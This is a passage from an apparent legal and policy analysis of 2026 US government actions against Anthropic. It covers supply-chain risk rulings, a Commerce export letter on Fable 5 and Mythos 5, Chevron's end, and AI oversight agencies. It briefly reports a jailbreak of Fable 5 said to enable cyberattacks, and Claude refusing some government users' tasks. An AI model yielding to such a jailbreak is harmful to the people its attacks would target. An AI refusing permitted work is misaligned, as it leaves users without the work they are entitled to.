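The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found serious procedural errors. Before using § 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives, although an obvious one was simply to stop buying Claude. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it.

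Lin also saw the timing as evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would have sought a deal with a company he believed might sabotage the military.

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She struck down the designation and held that a permanent injunction was justified. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

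Anthropic lost one argument. It cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to claim that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. Her ruling therefore leaves room for a president to have every agency drop a supplier for a lawful reason. The Defense Department also remained free to buy AI from other companies.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the best case for the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on Claude in a weapon, but it does not explain why the department needed a statute about sabotage to stop relying on it.

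### The D.C. Circuit and "otherwise manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit was applying a different definition. Anthropic argued that the phrase "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, which describe sabotage and malice. Lawyers often read the end of a list this way. For example, if a library forbade visitors to "steal, maliciously damage or otherwise handle" its rare books, few people would think the rule covered a scholar turning the pages.

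The court rejected this reading by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He read the statute as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, which counted as manipulating its design and operation.

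The text gives Katsas some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". But every developer shapes what its product will and won't do. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers almost every software company. Contractors must then rely on the statute's other requirements, such as the rule that an exclusion be necessary for national security. Those offer limited protection if judges readily accept the department's assessment of the risk.

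Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being branded a national security threat. She thought Congress had been worried about foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both opinions. At the hearing in May, Henderson had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

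The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might fail when the military needed it.

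These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Anthropic cannot change a model that the department is already running, but it decides how to train the next one. The practical question is whether the department would notice a new refusal before relying on that one. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new version first, and that the government's record contained no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate.

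The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin discussed only one such incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, so it is weak evidence about how a version built for national security work would behave.

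On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also excused the department's procedural errors because following the proper procedure would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had refused to excuse similar errors under § 3252 because Hegseth might have decided differently with better information. The majority's approach gives officials who have already made up their minds little reason to follow the procedure.

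### Where the supply chain case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court (*en banc*). The company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no question of broad significance.

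By early December 2026, the court had not announced a decision on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the disagreement between Henderson and her colleagues gives the other judges a substantial issue to resolve.

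For now, the government's victory matters more to defence contractors than Anthropic's does because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out, the government needed to win only one of the two cases. A contractor that uses Claude in its work for the department still risks breaching its contract, even though a judge has struck down the § 3252 designation. An early Lawfare analysis predicted serious legal trouble for Anthropic's designation. So far that prediction has held for § 3252 but not for FASCSA.

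### How export controls came to cover a chatbot

Export controls restrict what people in the United States may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system for products with both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and physical goods such as chips. They also cover "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

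The export rules also cover sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

BIS normally tells exporters what needs a licence by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions often followed.

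At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, shortly after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement applied to a user in Canada, a foreign student in Ohio and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

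The department was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had reportedly found in Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

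Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later gave Congress a third account. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models under voluntary agreements. Without a published evaluation, outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for giving certain trusted partners access to Mythos 5. Those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. The letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5.

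S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the controls had been temporary and that the department had partially reversed them after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations, which would be around June 30. If the reversal was only partial, some licence requirement may have survived.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. Both apply only if giving someone access to a model is an export.

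Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible", even though he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply chain case. But he published his article on June 15, a day before Bloomberg printed the letter, so he had to guess at its legal basis. He also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. On his reading, the export rules could cover parts of a frontier model, but perhaps not the part that the letter restricted.

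The model's weights fit the rules best, because anyone who has them can run the model. A control on weights could stop Anthropic from giving a copy to a foreign employee. It would not affect ordinary users, because they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get back answers without receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that this exchange probably does not "release" the model to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if nothing reveals the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The Mayer Brown lawyers noted in Mondaq that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, take the same approach to software that customers use over the internet. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website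 when the letter arrived.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, giving someone access to the model begins to look like a slow way of transferring the model itself.

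But the export rules already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. A programmer writes source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. People can hardly read object code, but with effort an engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. The rules still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If they allow that risk, the possibility of distillation seems a poor reason to treat each chatbot conversation as a release.

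Rozenshtein also suggested that a particular answer might be controlled technology if it contained the information someone needed to build a controlled cyber weapon. This is the most convincing theory for the dangerous answers, since the user clearly receives them, but it supports a much smaller restriction. In his letter, Lutnick named the models rather than any category of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items that those answers would help someone build. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous material, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

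In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The Mayer Brown lawyers and Rozenshtein both took this as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. The bill is evidence for that view but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes passes a law to settle doubt about a power an agency already has.

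Anthropic might have had a separate defence, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. But this defence would have been awkward to combine with the argument about access, because the company would have had to say that offering Fable online distributed it to the public while also maintaining that users never received the model.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority by treating access as a release, and that the models' output was the kind of informational material that Congress has protected in sanctions law. The court appears not to have ruled on either argument by early December. It might never do so, because the APA's provisions on judicial review do not apply to decisions under the 2018 Act,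 and a court may dismiss a challenge to a restriction that has ended.

Based on the published arguments, the letter's worldwide reach looks hard to defend. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries, and the department did not explain how that justified cutting off a software company's staff in Canada. A letter covering only model weights, or only users connected with those countries, would have been easier to defend.

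### The voluntary testing order

The June 12 letter came ten days after Trump's order on voluntary review, which developers can legally decline. Those that take part could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and would work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to use the model early.

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, a developer that was evidently OpenAI announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. Mondaq quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, after a delay of about two weeks.

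OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, but each company gave a new model to a list of partners known to the government. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought the delay was sensible or because it wanted good relations with the administration. It had also just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, which may have influenced its decision.

At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer can still refuse to take part, but it has to consider whether a letter might follow. If export law does not cover remote access, the administration is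 gaining cooperation partly from a power it may not have.

### Orders to one company and rules for all

The government can act faster by ordering one company to do something than by writing a rule. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the June letter, whereas a rule with public comment often takes a year or more. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting for a rule would have been reckless. The department could also loosen the restriction quickly, and began to do so after two weeks.

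The same speed lets officials skip work that might have improved the decision. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had no interagency review. If Anthropic had applied for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have reviewed the application, but the letter that created the requirement did not need their approval. Michael's memo on the supply chain risk was just as hurried. In both cases, the government acted more broadly than its stated concern required and later narrowed its position. It stopped defending the ban on contractors' unrelated business and exempted trusted partners from the export letter.

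A general rule would also have made officials state their concerns in terms that applied to other developers. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable. If so, a rule based on that capability would have restricted both companies, and the administration would have had to decide whether the danger justified the burden on the whole industry. The Mayer Brown lawyers pointed out that BIS already has a temporary category for new technologies, which it could use to publish technical limits for every developer.

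Singling out a company also invites suspicion about motive. Hegseth celebrated the export directive as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department is a different department and had received a specific warning about a specific model, so his reaction does not show that it acted from spite. But Lin found that the earlier exclusion was retaliation, and without a public standard to cite, Commerce could do little to show that the June letter was different.

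Members of both parties raised these problems at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more government rules on frontier model releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said the framework for now was the voluntary one in Trump's June order.

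## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

If the Commerce Department writes a general rule for frontier models, a developer can ask a court whether the statute authorizes the rule. Until June 2024, courts applying Chevron deference often accepted the department's reading when the statute was ambiguous.

### How Chevron deference worked

The doctrine took its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided that a whole industrial plant could count as one "stationary source", so a company could alter a single machine without a permit. The Supreme Court upheld that decision and set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the exact question in dispute and, if so, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even one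 the judge thought was wrong.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI explained the steps of Chevron deference with a dispute over electric motors in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024). In Bullock's account, Congress had empowered the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department set them for motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. NEMA, a manufacturers' association, sued because it thought motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small.

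The full dispute was more technical, because Congress had defined the term by referring to NEMA's own manual. The Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011) quotes the definition, which covers a NEMA general-purpose motor "built in a two-digit frame number series in accordance with" the manual's 1987 edition. Frame numbers measure physical size. A 56-frame motor, for example, is 3.5 inches from the centre of its shaft to its base. Other tables in the manual also separated small motors from medium ones by power, and listed no small motor above 1 horsepower. The judges had to decide whether Congress had adopted only the size test or the power limits too.

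At the first step, two of the three judges found that the definition did not clearly include a power limit. Congress had written a horsepower range for larger motors into the same law, so it could easily have written one here. The reference to the manual also came after a comma and seemed to apply only to the frame numbers. At the second step, the two judges found the department's reading reasonable, partly because manufacturers' catalogues advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower in these small frames as general-purpose motors. They therefore upheld the standards. The third judge thought the whole definition plainly followed the manual and would have struck the standards down.

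### The same case under Loper Bright

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a rule that made fishing companies pay for government observers on their boats. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means. They reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and that unclear wording does not show that Congress wanted an agency to choose the meaning.

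NEMA would have a better chance today because it would only have to persuade the judges that its reading was the better one. In 2011 it had to show that the definition clearly ruled out the department's reading. It could cite a House committee report that described the standards as covering motors "of less than one horsepower", and the department's own statement, made while writing the rule, that the manual applied to "all facets" of the definition.

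The department might still win. The majority's points about the comma and the missing horsepower range also bear on which reading is best, and the two judges called the department's interpretation "strongly supported". Bullock claimed only that lawsuits like NEMA's would probably succeed more often. The 2011 decision still stands because the Supreme Court said that overruling Chevron did not reopen past rulings that particular agency actions were lawful.

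Judges may still learn from the agency. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), they give its view more weight if it studied the question thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. The catalogues might impress a judge who knew little about motors, while the "all facets" statement would count against the department. Bullock thought this was hardly deference, since the agency's view matters only as far as it persuades the judge.

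Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. A judge then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency gave good reasons for its choice, but does not make the choice. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, companies must report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the statute leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Congress could similarly require AI developers to report a "serious security incident" and expressly leave an agency to define that phrase by regulation.

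### What Bullock and others expected

In an analysis published in May 2024, a month before the decision, Bullock predicted that the end of Chevron would affect AI more than most fields. Courts had deferred to agencies most readily on technical subjects that change quickly, because agencies can build expertise and usually act faster than Congress. Both advantages matter a great deal for AI, because even specialists understand it poorly and it often develops unexpected abilities.

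He also thought rules based on old statutes would be especially easy to challenge. Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the FTC Act in 1938, long before chatbots existed. Lawyers can dispute how such a phrase applies to a new technology, and Chevron had let agencies settle many of those disputes.

Kelsey Quinn's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*, published by the New Lines Institute, was more pessimistic. Quinn called AI "perhaps the field most affected" and feared that agencies would have to persuade judges with no technical background to accept every regulation. This overstates the change, because judges still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. For example, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is mostly a factual question, although it is a legal question whether that ability makes it a "frontier model"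 under a particular statute.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Howard Shelanski, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, discussed the problem at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025). Scientists can measure how often workers exposed to a given amount of coal dust develop silicosis, a lung disease, but deciding what level is "dangerous" is a matter of policy. If Congress uses that word in a statute without saying who decides what level qualifies, a judge may have to decide.

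The end of Chevron also put less existing regulation at risk in AI than in older fields, according to Amon (2024) in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*. There were few AI rules to challenge, while environmental regulators had relied on Chevron for decades. Amon worried more that agencies would become too cautious to write new AI rules. Former officials at the National Academies workshop also expected agency lawyers to become more careful. This caution would be hard to measure, because rules that agencies never propose don't lead to court cases.

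Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies rather than models, welcomed the decision. In Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, he argued that judges should resolve ambiguities even in technical statutes, because otherwise agencies could keep expanding their own powers. He expected the effects to take years and perhaps to be smaller than others predicted, noting that the Supreme Court had not relied on Chevron since 2016. But lower courts decide far more cases, and they applied Chevron until it was overruled, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) points out.

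Ball worried mainly that agencies would avoid formal rules and govern by guidance and private emails, which are harder to challenge. In 2026 the Commerce Department relied on a letter to Anthropic and a voluntary testing programme, which fits this prediction. But this is weak evidence that Loper Bright was the cause, because officials wanted to act quickly and the president opposed new regulations anyway.

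Some lawyers thought the decision's importance was exaggerated. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote in their memorandum *After Chevron* that the doctrine affected the result only when a judge disagreed with an agency's reading but found it reasonable. In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, the law professor Anuj Desai called the ruling "an expressive act" by which the Court asserted its independence from the president.

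Chevron deference mattered in a limited set of cases, as Bamberger and colleagues argue, but rules on frontier AI would often be among them, because most of the agencies' powers come from statutes whose drafters never considered the technology. Bullock's forecast is therefore most convincing for new rules under old laws. It is less convincing for rules under a future AI statute, since Congress can decide how much discretion to give agencies.

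### Defining "frontier model" under three statutes

Bullock suggested two ways for Congress to protect a new law. Congress could direct judges to defer to a named agency's reasonable reading of particular provisions, which would restore Chevron deference for that law alone. Or it could explicitly grant the agency discretion, for instance to define "frontier model".

The second option is safer because judges of all persuasions accept that Congress may give agencies some discretion over policy. Ball thought Congress was free to take the first option because the majority in *Loper Bright* relied on the APA, an ordinary statute. But Justice Thomas wrote separately that Chevron also violated the Constitution, and Bamberger and colleagues saw hints of the same view in the majority's opinion.

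Suppose Congress requires developers to report any theft of a frontier model, and the Commerce Department issues a rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A start-up whose model used 3 × 10^25 sues. The outcome depends heavily on how Congress wrote the statute.

If Congress left "frontier model" undefined, the judge must find the best meaning, which might be "one of the most capable models available". The start-up would have a strong case if the leading models had used a hundred times as much computation as its own. Under Chevron, the department might have won by showing that 10^25 was a reasonable threshold, since the EU uses the same number. Now the department would need better evidence, such as tests showing that models of this size perform nearly as well as the best. The start-up could also point out that the department proposed a threshold of 10^26 in 2024.

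If the statute covered frontier models "as determined by the Secretary", the judge would probably conclude that Congress had left the threshold to the department. The start-up would then have to show that the department's choice was arbitrary, perhaps because officials had ignored good evidence that models of this size posed no unusual danger. But a rule that treated every spam filter as a frontier model would fail, because no sensible meaning of "frontier" includes spam filters.

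If Congress had fixed the threshold at 10^26, the start-up would win easily, as it would have under Chevron, because the department cannot lower a number that Congress set. But a fixed number can still leave questions for judges, such as whether "training" includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

Congress could combine the last two approaches by setting 10^26 as the starting threshold and letting the Secretary change it by regulation, much as SB 1047 would have done in California. The statute could also require the Secretary to consider models' capabilities and the risks they pose to public safety.

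### Major questions and nondelegation

An agency's discretion to define a term does not give it new powers. If Congress required only reports, the Secretary could not demand licences by relying on the authority to define "frontier model". A claim that large would also need clear authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied that doctrine to reject a broad claim of power over the electricity industry.

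The major questions doctrine makes an ambitious reading of an old statute harder to defend than *Loper Bright* alone would. To require every developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model, the FTC would need more than a plausible argument that releasing an untested model is "unfair". A demand for information under the Defense Production Act looks less vulnerable because it costs companies much less. But judges have no precise test for when a question becomes major, and the majority in the 2026 tariff case was divided over whether to rely on the doctrine.

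The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its legislative power to another branch. In practice, Congress can give broad discretion to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review notes in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in 2025, a nonprofit challenged a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, among others. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC an almost unlimited power to tax. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the majority found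 that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance by requiring contributions to be "sufficient" to support the programmes, because the FCC would break the law by collecting much more or much less.

This helps anyone drafting an AI statute with express delegations. An instruction to cover models that pose serious risks to public safety seems at least as clear as an instruction to collect a sufficient amount. The Court expects Congress to give more guidance when an agency's power is greater, so a licensing power would need more than a reporting duty.

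Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, added that the end of Chevron and the use of the major questions doctrine had "substantially mitigated" concerns about broad delegations, a passage quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*. If other justices share his view, *Loper Bright* may have made it easier for Congress to delegate power openly, while making it harder for agencies to claim powers based on ambiguous wording.

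A related doctrine restricts handing government power to private parties. The FCC relies on a private company to estimate the fund's costs, and the Court allowed this because the company only advises. A law that let a private body write binding safety standards for AI developers, with no agency able to reject them, would be easier to challenge in court.

### Challenges years after a rule

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court also made old rules easier to challenge. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Companies generally have six years to sue under the APA, and the government argued that this period had ended before the truck stop opened. The Court held that the six years begin when a rule injures the particular plaintiff.

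An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule issued in 2027, even if every older developer had accepted it. Congress can prevent this by setting a deadline for all challenges in a new statute, such as 60 days after a rule's publication. Without such a deadline, *Corner Post* and *Loper Bright* together leave a rule open to challenge as long as new companies keep entering the industry. A court decision upholding the rule would give it some protection, because other judges may have to follow that precedent.

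### What courts have done since 2024

Litigation over net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers to block or slow lawful traffic, supports Bullock's forecast about old statutes. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld one set of these rules under Chevron. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down a similar set after deciding for itself that broadband was an "information service", a category that Congress defined in 1996 and largely shielded from this kind of regulation. The statutory definitions had not changed between the two cases, so the loss of deference probably explains the different outcomes.

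The FTC also lost an early case over its ban on most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. Bamberger and colleagues noted that a federal judge in Texas cited *Loper Bright* when she temporarily blocked the ban in July 2024. She struck it down the next month. The case concerned the FTC's power to write rules about unfair competition, so it does not settle what the agency can do to protect consumers from AI.

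Agencies have won some cases without deference. Bamberger and colleagues expected an early test from a Labor Department rule on employee benefit plans. The rule lets plan managers consider environmental and social factors when they invest. Another Texas judge had upheld it under Chevron in 2023. The appeals court sent the case back to him after *Loper Bright*, and in February 2025 he upheld the rule again on his own reading of the statute. The D.C. Circuit likewise accepted the government's broad reading of the supply-chain statute in the Anthropic case.

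The best evidence for Bullock's drafting advice comes from court rulings on overtime pay. Congress exempted certain white-collar employees from overtime rules and told the Secretary of Labor to define who they are. In September 2024 the Fifth Circuit relied on that instruction to uphold a rule that employees must earn a minimum salary to be exempt. Two months later, a Texas judge struck down a newer rule that raised the minimum. He found that the salary requirement had come close to replacing the statute's test, which concerns the work people do. The delegation helped the department, but only within the limits of the statute's wording.

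These cases cannot show how much more often agencies now lose, and none of them involved a rule on frontier models.

### What AI bills leave to judges

Of the main federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the third imaginary statute. Its trigger of 10^26 operations leaves judges little room to disagree about which developers it covers, except over how to count the operations. The 2023 framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley was much less precise. It referred to "sophisticated" general-purpose models, and courts would have had to define that phrase if Congress had enacted it without naming anyone else to do so.

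The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which depends on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", is more likely to cause disputes. A judge would probably give considerable weight to the Secretary's technical findings about what the model can do. But under *Loper Bright* the judge would decide independently whether a danger that might materialise in six months is "imminent", because that is a question about the statute's meaning, unless Congress defined the word or expressly let the Secretary define it.

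*Loper Bright* governs how federal courts review federal agencies, so it does not decide how much deference a California court owes a California agency. Ball made this point about SB 1047 while the bill was before the legislature, and it also applies to the state laws passed since.

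## Who should oversee developers: a new agency, an existing office or private auditors?

A statute that lets an official decide which risks are "imminent" has to say who that official is. Congress could create an agency for AI, give new powers to an existing office, make developers hire private auditors, or combine these approaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would check the largest developers and the Commerce Department would license the auditors.

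| | New agency | Existing office | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Must recruit from scratch against AI companies' salaries | Already tests models, with limited staff and money | Can pay market salaries, but few firms do this work yet |
| Speed | Probably a year or more before it opens | Can keep testing while it writes rules | Must wait for licensing rules, then for qualified firms |
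| Independence | Depends on whether the president can dismiss its heads | Answers to a cabinet secretary | Depends on a developer's fees |
| Cost | Highest for taxpayers | Lower for taxpayers | Falls mainly on developers |
| Legal risk | Courts may strike down job protection for its heads | Low, once Congress grants the powers | High if no agency can overrule the auditors |

### Starting an agency from nothing

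Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework proposed an independent body that would have strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff and track AI's effects on employment as well as its dangers. The senators' 2025 bill relied on the Department of Energy instead. That department already employs people cleared to handle nuclear weapons secrets, so it could test a model for such knowledge much sooner than a new body could.

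A new agency has to find offices, hire staff and write rules before it can supervise anyone. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, partly with staff from other regulators.

The bills from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would address a new agency's slow start by making developers wait. They would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under the House version, nobody could train or modify a system above 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This would prevent a gap in supervision, but Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely, without voting for a pause, by refusing to fund the staff.

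### Can the president dismiss the agency's heads?

Legislators usually create a commission, rather than enlarge a department, to keep decisions at some distance from the president. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), holding that President Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner over policy because Congress had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

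*Trump v. Slaughter* put that protection in doubt. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and asked the parties to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. At the hearing in December 2025, most of the justices seemed to favour the president.

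Trump's argument that the president must control the people who exercise executive power applies at least as well to an AI commission. In 1935 the Court described the FTC as a body that mainly investigated and advised, whereas an AI commission would probably write binding rules and order models off the market. In another case, the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI regulator would not resemble a central bank. Congress would be wise to assume, when designing an AI agency, that a president can dismiss its heads at will.

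An agency can keep operating after losing this protection. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on removing members of the board that oversees accounting firms, but it let the board continue its work. The loss would matter more in practice, because a developer on good terms with the White House could ask the president to replace a commissioner who had ruled against it.

Congress can still restrain officials by setting rules for how they make decisions. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes several such limits on the bill's emergency power. A provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could challenge the order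 in federal court in Washington.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have found it harder to use an export letter against Anthropic, though the department could have argued that its concern was foreign military intelligence. Procedural limits like these are a safer choice for Congress than job protection because they do not depend on whether *Humphrey's Executor* remains good law.

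### Building on CAISI

CAISI, the government's AI testing office, is the obvious candidate. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The department announced it in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. No statute establishes CAISI, and it relies on NIST's general research powers and on a 2020 law that requires NIST to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. Neither lets it order a company to do anything.

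The Commerce Secretary can therefore close the office or change its purpose without asking Congress. In June 2025 Secretary Lutnick dropped "safety" from the office's name and said it would be the industry's main point of contact in the government.

CAISI tests models with developers' permission. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release, and CAISI also works with Google DeepMind. A developer can refuse a test it dislikes. It may also worry about how the Commerce Department will use the results, since the head of the department's export bureau pointed to CAISI when he defended the June restrictions on Anthropic.

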